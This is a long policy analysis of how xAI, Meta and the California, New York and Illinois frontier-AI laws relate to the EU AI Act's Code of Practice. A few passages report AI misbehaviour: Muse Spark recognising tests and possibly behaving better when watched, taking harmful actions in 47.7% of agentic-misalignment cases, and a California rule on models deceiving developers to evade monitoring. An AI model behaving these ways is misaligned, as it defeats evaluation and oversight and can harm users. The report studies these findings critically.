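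How much xAI's conduct has changed is less clear. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but xAI mentions tiers for each category without publishing any. It also dropped its two numerical limits, which were poor but were the only conditions an outsider could have checked. The June version omits the earlier versions' section on third-party review and the names of outside organisations that had helped identify dangerous steps in weapons development. It also doesn't promise the independent evaluation that the Code normally requires. The unredacted copy for the AI Office may fill these gaps.

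In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade. Its cutoff for evidence was in June, so the grade mostly reflects what xAI did before the new framework.

Misuse of Grok has led to a more public failure. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that authorities in several countries have opened inquiries into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. Such images are not among the four risks named in the safety chapter, though signatories must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. In its filing, SpaceX addresses problems of this kind in general terms, writing that it devotes significant resources to testing its AI but may not find every failure in advance, and that third parties have used such technology for improper purposes.

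### Who holds the commitment now

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The Commission's list of signatories still named xAI in September and did not mention SpaceX. xAI LLC also issued the June framework, so the business has kept its own legal identity. Most likely, xAI LLC holds the commitment and SpaceX decides how much money and staff it gets. If SpaceX offered Grok in Europe under its own name, it would probably have to sign the chapter itself or show compliance another way.

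The people responsible for keeping the commitment may have changed. Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of staff departures. An investor group later complained that SpaceX had left this out of its IPO filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX does acknowledge in the filing that it is still putting in place the management team, controls and procedures its AI business needs, and the safety chapter's commitment on responsibility for risk depends on these.

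SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has at least told investors that European rules could affect its business. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the company listed the AI Act among xAI's regulatory risks, alongside the laws of California and New York. In the prospectus that Reuters reviewed, SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries into abusive images. Bradford's theory depends on this threat of losing market access, and SpaceX takes it seriously enough to disclose it.

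## Meta: refusal to sign

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, did not sign any part of the Code. It has continued to release AI models in the EU, so its conduct can show whether the AI Act can influence a developer that made no commitments under the Code.

### Kaplan's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that the company would not sign it. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kaplan argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures, which he did not specify, went far beyond the scope of the Act.

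According to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*, Meta had already called the Act unpredictable, and in February its public policy director had said that European rules delayed products or watered them down. President Trump had also pressed the EU to abandon the Act that April, so Meta could expect some support in Washington.

The complaint about uncertainty is partly fair. The safety chapter leaves each developer to set its own acceptable level of risk and to look for systemic risks beyond the four the chapter names, so a signatory can't be sure that the AI Office will agree with its choices. The copyright chapter doesn't settle whether its crawling rules cover training outside Europe. But most of these doubts come from the Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs. A signatory at least has a list of measures that the Commission has accepted, while Meta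 has to guess what the AI Office would consider adequate.

Quintais described the risk of losing the data-mining exception by ignoring opt-out signals. Signing might also have increased that risk, because a court could hold a signatory to its promise. Kaplan did not mention this.

His claim that the Code goes beyond the Act is easier to check. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and the Code adds independent evaluators, 20 business days of testing and a limit on delaying outsiders' findings. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, and the Code adds a contact point for complaints. The Commission maintains that the Code does not extend anyone's obligations, which is true in the sense that nobody has to sign it. But a company that does sign clearly commits to more than the wording of the Act requires.

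Meta's phrase "far beyond" still seems exaggerated, at least for the safety chapter. The legislators did not define the state of the art, so somebody had to decide what good testing involves. Meta later had an outside organisation, Apollo Research, test its new flagship model, which suggests it did not find the idea of independent evaluation very strange.

### The European companies' letter

Kaplan also cited a letter from more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral. Earlier that month they had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" and postpone the Act's main obligations by two years. Kaplan said Meta shared their concern that the rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the businesses that wanted to build on it. The Commission ruled out a pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

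The letter supports Meta's complaint about the Act better than its decision not to sign the Code. The companies wanted more time before the Act applied to them, which is compatible with using the Code once it did. Mistral signed both the letter and the Code. Many of the letter's other signatories buy AI models or build on them, so they stood to gain from the documentation that developers must supply under the Code's transparency chapter.

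### What Meta has filed

Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from any of the Act's requirements. The Commission pointed this out in its response, according to Engadget. Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, into compliance. Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, had to comply from its release in April 2026.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is the best public evidence that the company is trying to comply. Article 53 requires every developer to publish such a summary, and Meta's follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. In it, Meta names its Irish subsidiary as the provider, gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model went on the EU market, and answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed the Code.

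Meta reports using more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. Its sources include public posts on Facebook and Instagram, licensed datasets, crawled web pages, conversations with its AI, and material generated by other models. Meta prepared another summary for Muse Image, dated 6 July 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market.

Some of Meta's answers about Muse Spark are thin. When asked in the template for the most relevant websites it crawled, Meta gives only a link to a page about its crawlers. It gives the same link when asked which opt-out signals it respected, although it writes elsewhere that its crawlers are designed to respect standard web protocols. Signing the copyright chapter would have committed Meta to obeying robots.txt. Since it did not sign, the opt-out answer was the obvious place to explain what it does instead.

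AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gives the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The group found that Meta followed the template's structure but put key information on other pages. It scored the section on crawled data at 24 out of 100 for usefulness and the section on AI-generated data at zero. So Meta has published the document the law requires, but an author or photographer would learn little from it about whether Meta used their work.

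Meta appears to have published no gap analysis or other account of its "alternative adequate means". One may still exist, because developers send such explanations to the AI Office, which keeps them confidential. The public record can therefore show whether Meta has done what the Act requires it to do publicly, but provides only indirect evidence about the other requirements.

### Meta's framework beside the safety chapter

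Article 55 applies to Muse Spark if the model poses systemic risk, which is likely. The summary does not give the computing power used for training, but the amount of data allows a rough estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. If Meta trained the model once on 30 trillion tokens, the number of parameters needed to reach the Act's threshold would be

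10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^10

or about 56 billion. If the three categories of data overlap completely, leaving only 10 trillion tokens, the figure would be about 170 billion. Neither would be unusual for a model that Meta compares with the best of its competitors'.

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 and replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. The new framework mentions neither the AI Act nor the Code, but it covers much of the same ground as the Code's safety chapter.

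| Subject | Safety chapter | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Those trained with at least 10^26 operations, or likely to be more capable than earlier models in a risk area |
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
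| Review of the framework | Every twelve months, or sooner if it may be failing | The same |
| Outside evaluators | Required unless an exception applies | Involved "where appropriate" |
| Reports on models | Full report to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Public report, with redactions |
| Updates to those reports | At least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | When circumstances materially change the assessment |
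| Security | A goal that specifies which attackers to stop | Controls against "internal and external threat actors" |

Meta's rule for reviewing its framework follows the Code almost word for word. Meta will update the framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined. A passage on security in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also uses the EU legal terms "systemic risks" and "post-market monitoring". Meta's staff probably read the Code closely and used parts of it. Other features, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations and the protections for whistleblowers, match California's law instead.

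The largest gap between Meta's framework and the Code is manipulation. Meta's framework covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Meta acknowledges that some serious harms unfold gradually or can be partly repaired, but it leaves those to other processes. A slow campaign to change public opinion could easily fail the last condition. Meta tests for large-scale fraud under cybersecurity, but this covers only a small part of what the Code means by manipulation. Meta treats radiological and nuclear risks as an area for further research because an attacker's main difficulty is getting the materials, which an AI model can't supply.

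The April revision made it easier for a model to reach the "high" or "critical" level but relaxed what Meta must do when one does. Under the 2025 version, a model reached these levels only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it reaches them if it could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should qualify. The 2025 version also required Meta to stop development at the critical level and not to release the model at the high level. Meta may now continue in both cases if safeguards bring the risk down, which the Code also allows.

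Meta says that its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign the risk level, and that either can approve a release after consulting other teams. The company also describes separate "lines of defense", with an internal body that checks how teams manage risk. These arrangements resemble the Code's commitment on responsibility, although the chief AI officer, who is in charge of building the models, can also approve their release.

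### What Meta reported about Muse Spark

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without safety training, as the Code's rules on access would require, and concluded that the model was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It then added several layers of protection, including filters and monitoring for persistent misuse. On BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, the protected system refused or answered safely 98% of the time. Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and released the model.

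Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. Meta followed up and found that test recognition had some effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release it. Meta published the finding, which the Code does not require.

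Meta's framework includes an illustrative limit for loss of control that is hard to take seriously. It allows a model to take harmful actions in up to 50% of cases on a test called Agentic Misalignment. Meta's Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. The limit applies only once a model has certain capabilities. Meta published it the day before releasing Muse Spark, so it may have already known the model's result when it chose the figure.

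The report is dated 28 April, 14 business days after the release. That would have met the Code's deadline for a full Model Report if Meta had sent the AI Office an interim version at launch, but nothing public shows whether it did. Meta has continued to publish such reports. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, again describes a model that reached the high level before safeguards. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several agents at once to reason for longer.

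Meta already does most of what the safety chapter asks. It would have to add manipulation to the risks it covers, require outside evaluation and specify which attackers its security should stop. Those are real changes, but OpenAI signed the Code and still has no risk tiers for manipulation. On public evidence, Meta and some signatories differ less in practice than in what they have promised.

### Llama and European developers

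Meta had begun to treat Europe as a separate market a year before Kaplan's statement. In July 2024, it said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images, video or audio as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now*. A large text-only Llama model, due later that month, would still be available there.

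The immediate problem was privacy law. The DPC, Ireland's data protection regulator, learned in March 2024 that Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adults in the EU. The DPC raised concerns, and in June Meta told the regulator that it would pause the training. Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024) said that people could reach the company's objection form in three clicks and that Meta would honour every objection. The Decoder called the form complicated and noted that privacy campaigners had criticised the whole approach.

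The Act's duties for general-purpose models were still more than a year away, so they were probably not Meta's main reason for withholding the models. Privacy law doesn't fully explain the decision either, since the dispute was about training on Europeans' data, but Meta withheld only the multimodal models. It may have expected people's photographs to cause more legal trouble than their words, or it may have wanted to put pressure on European regulators, as The Decoder suspected.

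Meta put the restriction into the terms of use for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives people who live in the EU, and companies with their main place of business there, no rights to the multimodal models. It exempts people who only use a product built on one of these models. Every Llama 4 model Meta released can process images, so European developers lost access to the whole generation.

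Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* shows how odd the results were. An American company can build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, but a company in Paris can't build the same app. An engineer in Berlin may work with the model for an American employer but not on her own project. A European group's foreign subsidiary may use the model as long as the European part of the group isn't involved in the work.

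These terms were poorly suited to keeping Llama 4 out of the EU market, if that was Meta's aim, because products containing the model could still be sold there. They mostly burdened European developers. They also took Meta almost no effort, since it split the product by adding a few sentences to a licence after training was complete. This makes it a late fork in Siegmann and Anderljung's sense.

### The Muse releases

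Muse Spark did not follow this pattern. AIAL gives 8 April 2026 as the model's publication date, and Meta's form lists the same date for its release on the EU market. By then, the Act's duties for new models had applied for eight months, and Meta could have avoided them by keeping the model out of Europe.

The Muse agent, a product built on the model, took longer. *Meta Muse* (Hesse, 2026) explains that the agent can fill in forms, demand refunds and negotiate for its user, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. It became available in the United States on 8 September, the date of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that Canada followed later that month, Britain in November and the EU on 7 December.

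The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but British privacy law is similar to the EU's, and British users waited about two months longer than Canadians. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had spoken to Meta before the launch about letting people understand and control how the agent uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting. The EU launch came 13 days after that statement, so the AI Act can explain at most a few weeks of the EU's delay. Privacy law is a better explanation for the rest, though Meta may also have needed time to adapt the product and expand its capacity.

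Competition law also affects what Meta can do with AI in Europe. Meta had banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and later let them back for a fee. The Commission ordered it to restore the earlier terms for up to three years while an investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Vegvari reports that when the Muse agent reached the EU, Meta had not confirmed whether the agent's connection to WhatsApp would work in every member state. If that feature is late or missing, the competition case is a more likely cause than the Code.

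Meta had told the Commission about the launch in advance. Vegvari adds that the Commission has not designated the agent as a core platform service under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. So at least three bodies of EU law affect how Meta launches AI products, and attributing every delay to the AI Act would greatly overstate its effect.

### The open-source exemption

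When Kaplan made his announcement, Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Code seemed poorly suited to such a developer, because a company that has published its parameters can't monitor everyone who uses them, add a filter later or take the model back.

The Act exempts developers of open models from Article 53's two documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. To qualify, a developer must use a genuinely free and open licence and publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

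Llama 4 would probably have failed this test even if it had fallen below the systemic-risk threshold. Meta describes Llama's terms as a "bespoke commercial license", and they deny rights to developers in the EU, which makes them an awkward basis for claiming an exemption under EU law.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Publishing a model partly substitutes for documentation, because outsiders can examine it. But it does not make a dangerous model safer, and people who download the model can remove its safeguards by training it further. Under its own framework, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain openly released models. It left such attacks out of its tests of Muse Spark because users had no access to the model's parameters.

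Meta has since moved away from releasing its best models openly. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark, Meta's first new model in a year, as a closed alternative to the Llama strategy. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 without deciding whether to publish its parameters, although it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. In October, Meta released the more capable Muse Wonder and kept it closed.

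Meta has also released two open models. Muse Glimmer, a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, came out in August, and Muse Spark Open in October. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) links this strategy to the exemption. That is plausible for Glimmer, which is small and has a standard open licence, Apache 2.0, but doubtful for Muse Spark Open. If that model has the capabilities or training history of Muse Spark, it probably poses systemic risk under the Act, and all the duties apply whatever its licence.

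Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave different reasons for the split. According to Kitson, he said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance, neither of which is specific to Europe. Wang also wants open models to remain centred on the United States and expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, so Meta would have commercial and political reasons to release open models even without the Act.

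Several facts weaken the idea that Meta refused to sign the Code because of its open models. Kaplan did not mention them. The drafters had already made an important concession by ending the security commitment once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Mistral and IBM both release open models, and both signed. Meta still answered "No" in July 2026, when its leading model had been closed for three months, so openness can't explain its continued refusal, though it may have influenced the original decision.

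Glimmer also has no special terms for Europe, because the Apache licence gives everyone the same rights. So after the Act's duties took effect, Meta released at least one model to European developers on better terms than it had offered them for Llama 4.

### Compliance without a signature

For the models Meta has released since the duties began, the record best fits compliance without signing, not withdrawal. The company put Muse Spark on the EU market on the first day and has since brought the agent there too. It has published the required training summaries through its Irish company, and its safety framework contains rules very close to the Code's. Meta did split its product with the Llama licences, but it adopted those terms before the duties began, apparently mainly because of privacy law.

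This conclusion is firmer for Article 53 than for Article 55. The training summaries are public, though not very informative. Whether Meta's safety measures are adequate depends on its unpublished dealings with the AI Office and on how the office treats the missing assessment of manipulation.

Meta's refusal is weak evidence against trading up. A large market can change a company's conduct even if the company refuses to sign a voluntary document, and Meta's European paperwork is what one would expect from a company that finds the market too valuable to leave. But the refusal was also selective. Meta avoided any formal promise to look for manipulation, use independent evaluators or obey particular opt-out signals, and its public documents cover these points least.

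## California, New York and Illinois: similar duties in American law

Three American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, except for Illinois's rules on frameworks and audits, which start a year later. All three laws resemble the Code's safety chapter.

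If the states took these duties from Europe, that would be a de jure Brussels effect. The state laws also make the de facto effect harder to detect, because a developer that improved its framework in 2026 may have done so to satisfy California rather than the EU.

### What each law requires

The table draws mainly on a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

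| | Code's safety chapter | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control | As in California | As in California |
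| Framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Public | Public, with more detail than in California | Public, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in New York |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model unless an exception applies | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators | As in California | Yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
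| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The states' threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) had passed the states' threshold by May 2026. About fifteen others fell between the two thresholds. California's law may cover more companies than these estimates suggest, because it also applies to developers that have only begun training such a model, and it counts computing power used for later fine-tuning toward the threshold.

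The state laws also cover fewer kinds of harm than the Code. Under *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025), a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A campaign to manipulate voters would not normally qualify. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code also covers models that help human attackers.

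The states require more public disclosure than the EU. A large developer in California must publish its framework online, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about following it. California also requires summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Under the Code, a signatory's Model Report is not due until the model reaches the market.

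The rules on incidents differ in what a company must report and how quickly. Under the Code, a developer has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, even if nobody is hurt. In California, it has to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. They must report this even if no harm follows. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that this is the only trigger in SB 53 or the AI Act that clearly works without confirmed harm, though it did not compare SB 53 with the more detailed Code. In *What They Are Saying*, the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored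 SB 53, called the requirement a world first.

The Code's reporting deadlines vary with the kind of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report any critical safety incident. That is shorter than every deadline in the Code except the two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, such as an attack on a power grid.

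The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. The Code's outside evaluators test the models themselves, so a company could pass its Illinois audit without having done what the Code requires.

The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while California could fine it $1 million for each violation. But California could impose fines from January 2026, seven months before the Commission could.

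### Where California's rules came from

Much of SB 53 comes from SB 1047, a Californian bill that Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, before the EU had published the first draft of the Code. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their June 2025 report to justify the much lighter SB 53.

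The clearest acknowledgement of European influence is in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In a passage about which models to cover, it states that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The Working Group had pointed to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and to the regulator's freedom to consider other factors, such as a model's abilities or its number of business users. It wanted California to be able to change both the threshold and what it measures.

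California's final law has little of this European approach. It kept the 10^26 threshold, which CSIS traces to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. CSIS adds that the EU's negotiators had used Biden's threshold as a benchmark, so on this point the US partly influenced the EU. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust its scope, somewhat as the AI Office can, but the legislature removed that power. The Department of Technology now makes a recommendation each year, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

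Other documents from Sacramento credit the companies. In the law's findings, the legislature states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but their reporting was not consistent enough. Wiener's office wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a supporting letter whose signatories, including one of the bill's sponsors, traced the main provisions to the experts' report and some details to a Stanford index of developers' transparency. They called the bill's requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing. Anthropic supported the bill for much the same reason.

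The law's wording fits this account. A developer can meet its duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. If the legislature had taken this duty from the Code, it would probably have required something closer to the Code's confidential Model Report.

Europe could have influenced SB 53 without being mentioned, since an American senator gains little by crediting Brussels. The timing is consistent with this, as Wiener revised the bill in the same week that the EU published the Code. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* compared the new version to an even lighter form of the Code. But that comparison shows similarity rather than influence, and the Assembly's analysis mentions the Act, not the Code.

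Lawyers have disagreed about how similar these laws are to the EU's. Fine, in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, wrote that California had "followed suit" after the EU, as it did on privacy, but found few similarities beyond the basic idea of documented risk management. Fine mostly compared SB 53 with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. This makes the two regimes look less alike than a comparison with the Code's safety chapter would.

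CSIS thinks overlap in the people involved better explains the similarity. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani helped lead work on the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the Californian experts' report. Many of the same companies and campaign groups took part in both California and the EU. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which complained about the final Code, also opposed SB 53 unless it was amended.

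CSIS concludes that the rules evolved together and that a Brussels effect is unlikely to explain them. CSIS has a reason to prefer this conclusion, because it wants the federal government to build on the state laws and not see them as European imports. But the dates and the overlapping careers support the conclusion, and they fit Crum's experimentalist theory, in which jurisdictions facing the same problem learn from each other.

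Some duties are more likely than others to have been borrowed. Developers already had frameworks, capability thresholds and security measures, so neither legislature needed to get those ideas from the other. Incident reporting was less established as a voluntary practice. CSIS notes that it appears in most of the laws and bills it compared, but not necessarily in the promises companies made at the Seoul summit or in the framework Anthropic proposed to legislators. The EU had made it a legal duty in 2024. However, SB 1047 also had a 72-hour reporting rule. The European example may have encouraged California, but SB 53 didn't copy the Act's text and defines an incident quite differently.

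### New York and Illinois copied California

Copying between the states is much easier to show. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and an early version would also have required developers to hold back models that posed too high a risk. After California enacted SB 53, New York rewrote its own law to match.

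The amended RAISE Act uses California's term "critical safety incident" and its definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The earlier text had tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. New York also dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", meaning that other states moved towards a less controversial text once one existed.

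This was partly the opposite of trading up. New York weakened its fines and dropped its ban to match California, although it kept the shorter reporting deadline and requires more detailed frameworks. California had already weakened its own bill to satisfy opponents, removing audits that would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

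Illinois also used California's text. The definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely follows the one in SB 53. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats some of California's legislative findings almost word for word, including the remark that smaller companies' models may one day need a separate law.

The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is substantially modelled on the laws of California and New York. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president should have passed something similar, the Daily Herald reported.

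Illinois then went further than California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The idea could have come from California rather than Europe, because both SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53 had included it.

Legal copying normally leaves evidence, such as shared sentences, amendments that follow another state's law, and governors' references to a blueprint. Apart from one line in a committee analysis, no such evidence connects SB 53 to the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that California was the most likely American state to adopt rules like the EU's, but it seems to have done so mostly independently.

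### Whether European compliance counts in America

A state could also give the Code legal effect without copying it, by accepting compliance with the Code in place of compliance with the state's own rules. OpenAI asked California to do this. Its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025 about the Code and agreements with the federal government (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). According to PYMNTS, OpenAI proposed that California presume the Code's signatories comply with the state's rules, and argued that the Code already contained many of the requirements the state was considering.

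The request only partly fits Vogel's theory, because OpenAI wanted California to count the work it was doing for Europe toward the state's requirements, rather than to impose the European rules on its competitors. Those competitors could have used the same arrangement.

Following the Code does not satisfy California's SB 53. The law lets the state accept another set of rules only for incident reporting, and only if those rules are federal. A company can still mention the Code in its framework, because developers must describe there how they incorporate international standards.

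A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, came closer to what OpenAI had proposed. Under one provision, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet a requirement either by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, or by making an agreement with a federal agency. This is direct evidence that Illinois legislators knew about the European rules and thought them good enough to rely on. But the frontier AI law that Pritzker signed was SB 315.

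### The rest of the world

Few national governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe's relations with the United States, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled. Peru had passed two laws that followed the European model but seemed to lack the means to enforce them. Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore and several others had chosen lighter rules.

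South Korea's law uses European language about risk and transparency, but its maximum fine is about €21,000. CEPA says the EU AI Act has had limited influence abroad because it is complex and makes companies meet costly requirements before a product can go on sale. It also thinks the EU moved before international discussions had settled, so other governments had less reason to treat the Act as the standard.

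*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, found a similar pattern for general-purpose models. It examined the EU and nineteen countries that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the twenty had rules or policies in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Only South Korea also had a binding, economy-wide duty on AI companies to assess risks. The survey's categories come partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete than they otherwise might, but this can't explain the lack of binding law elsewhere.

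*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that in May 2026 only the EU and California required companies to report incidents specific to AI.

The American laws are therefore closer to the Code's safety chapter than the laws of most countries that borrowed from the AI Act. The countries CEPA describes mostly adopted the Act's general approach of sorting AI systems by risk, which need not produce duties like the Code's. The states, like the EU, wrote rules for the developers of the largest models, and they had the frameworks of companies based in the United States to work from. A law can evidently resemble the Code without copying much from it.

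### Separating Europe's influence from California's

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. This applies the reasoning behind the Brussels effect within the United States, and it would lead developers to behave in much the same way. In 2026, a company with a published framework, tested capability thresholds and an incident procedure might therefore be responding to EU law or to the state laws.

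The problem is greatest for Meta and xAI, since neither signed the whole Code. California law has required xAI to publish a framework since January 2026, regardless of what the company agreed to in Europe. It has almost certainly required the same of Meta, which uses the Californian threshold in its own framework. Meta's resemblance to the signatories therefore doesn't show that the EU has changed Meta's behaviour.

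The Code normally lets a company keep its framework confidential, so a passage that a developer wrote for the AI Office may be public only because California's SB 53 requires publication. OpenAI's framework serves both the EU and California, but CIO Dive described it in terms of the Californian law.

The two sets of rules may strengthen each other. If a company includes a European commitment in the framework it publishes for California, the state's attorney general may be able to enforce it, at least where it concerns catastrophic risk. xAI's promise in June 2026 to protect its models against state-sponsored attackers could be an example. If so, it would be wrong to credit either jurisdiction alone with the result.

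Comparing each company's documents from before July 2025 with its later ones can still separate some of the effects. The most useful passages are those that only one set of rules explains:

- Harmful manipulation, a goal naming the attackers that security must stop, and minimum periods for outside testing point to the Code.
- The figures of 10^26 operations, 50 casualties and $1 billion, and reports on models that deceive their developers, point to California.
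- Thresholds for biological weapons, yearly reviews and protection of model parameters fit both, and many companies had some of these before either.

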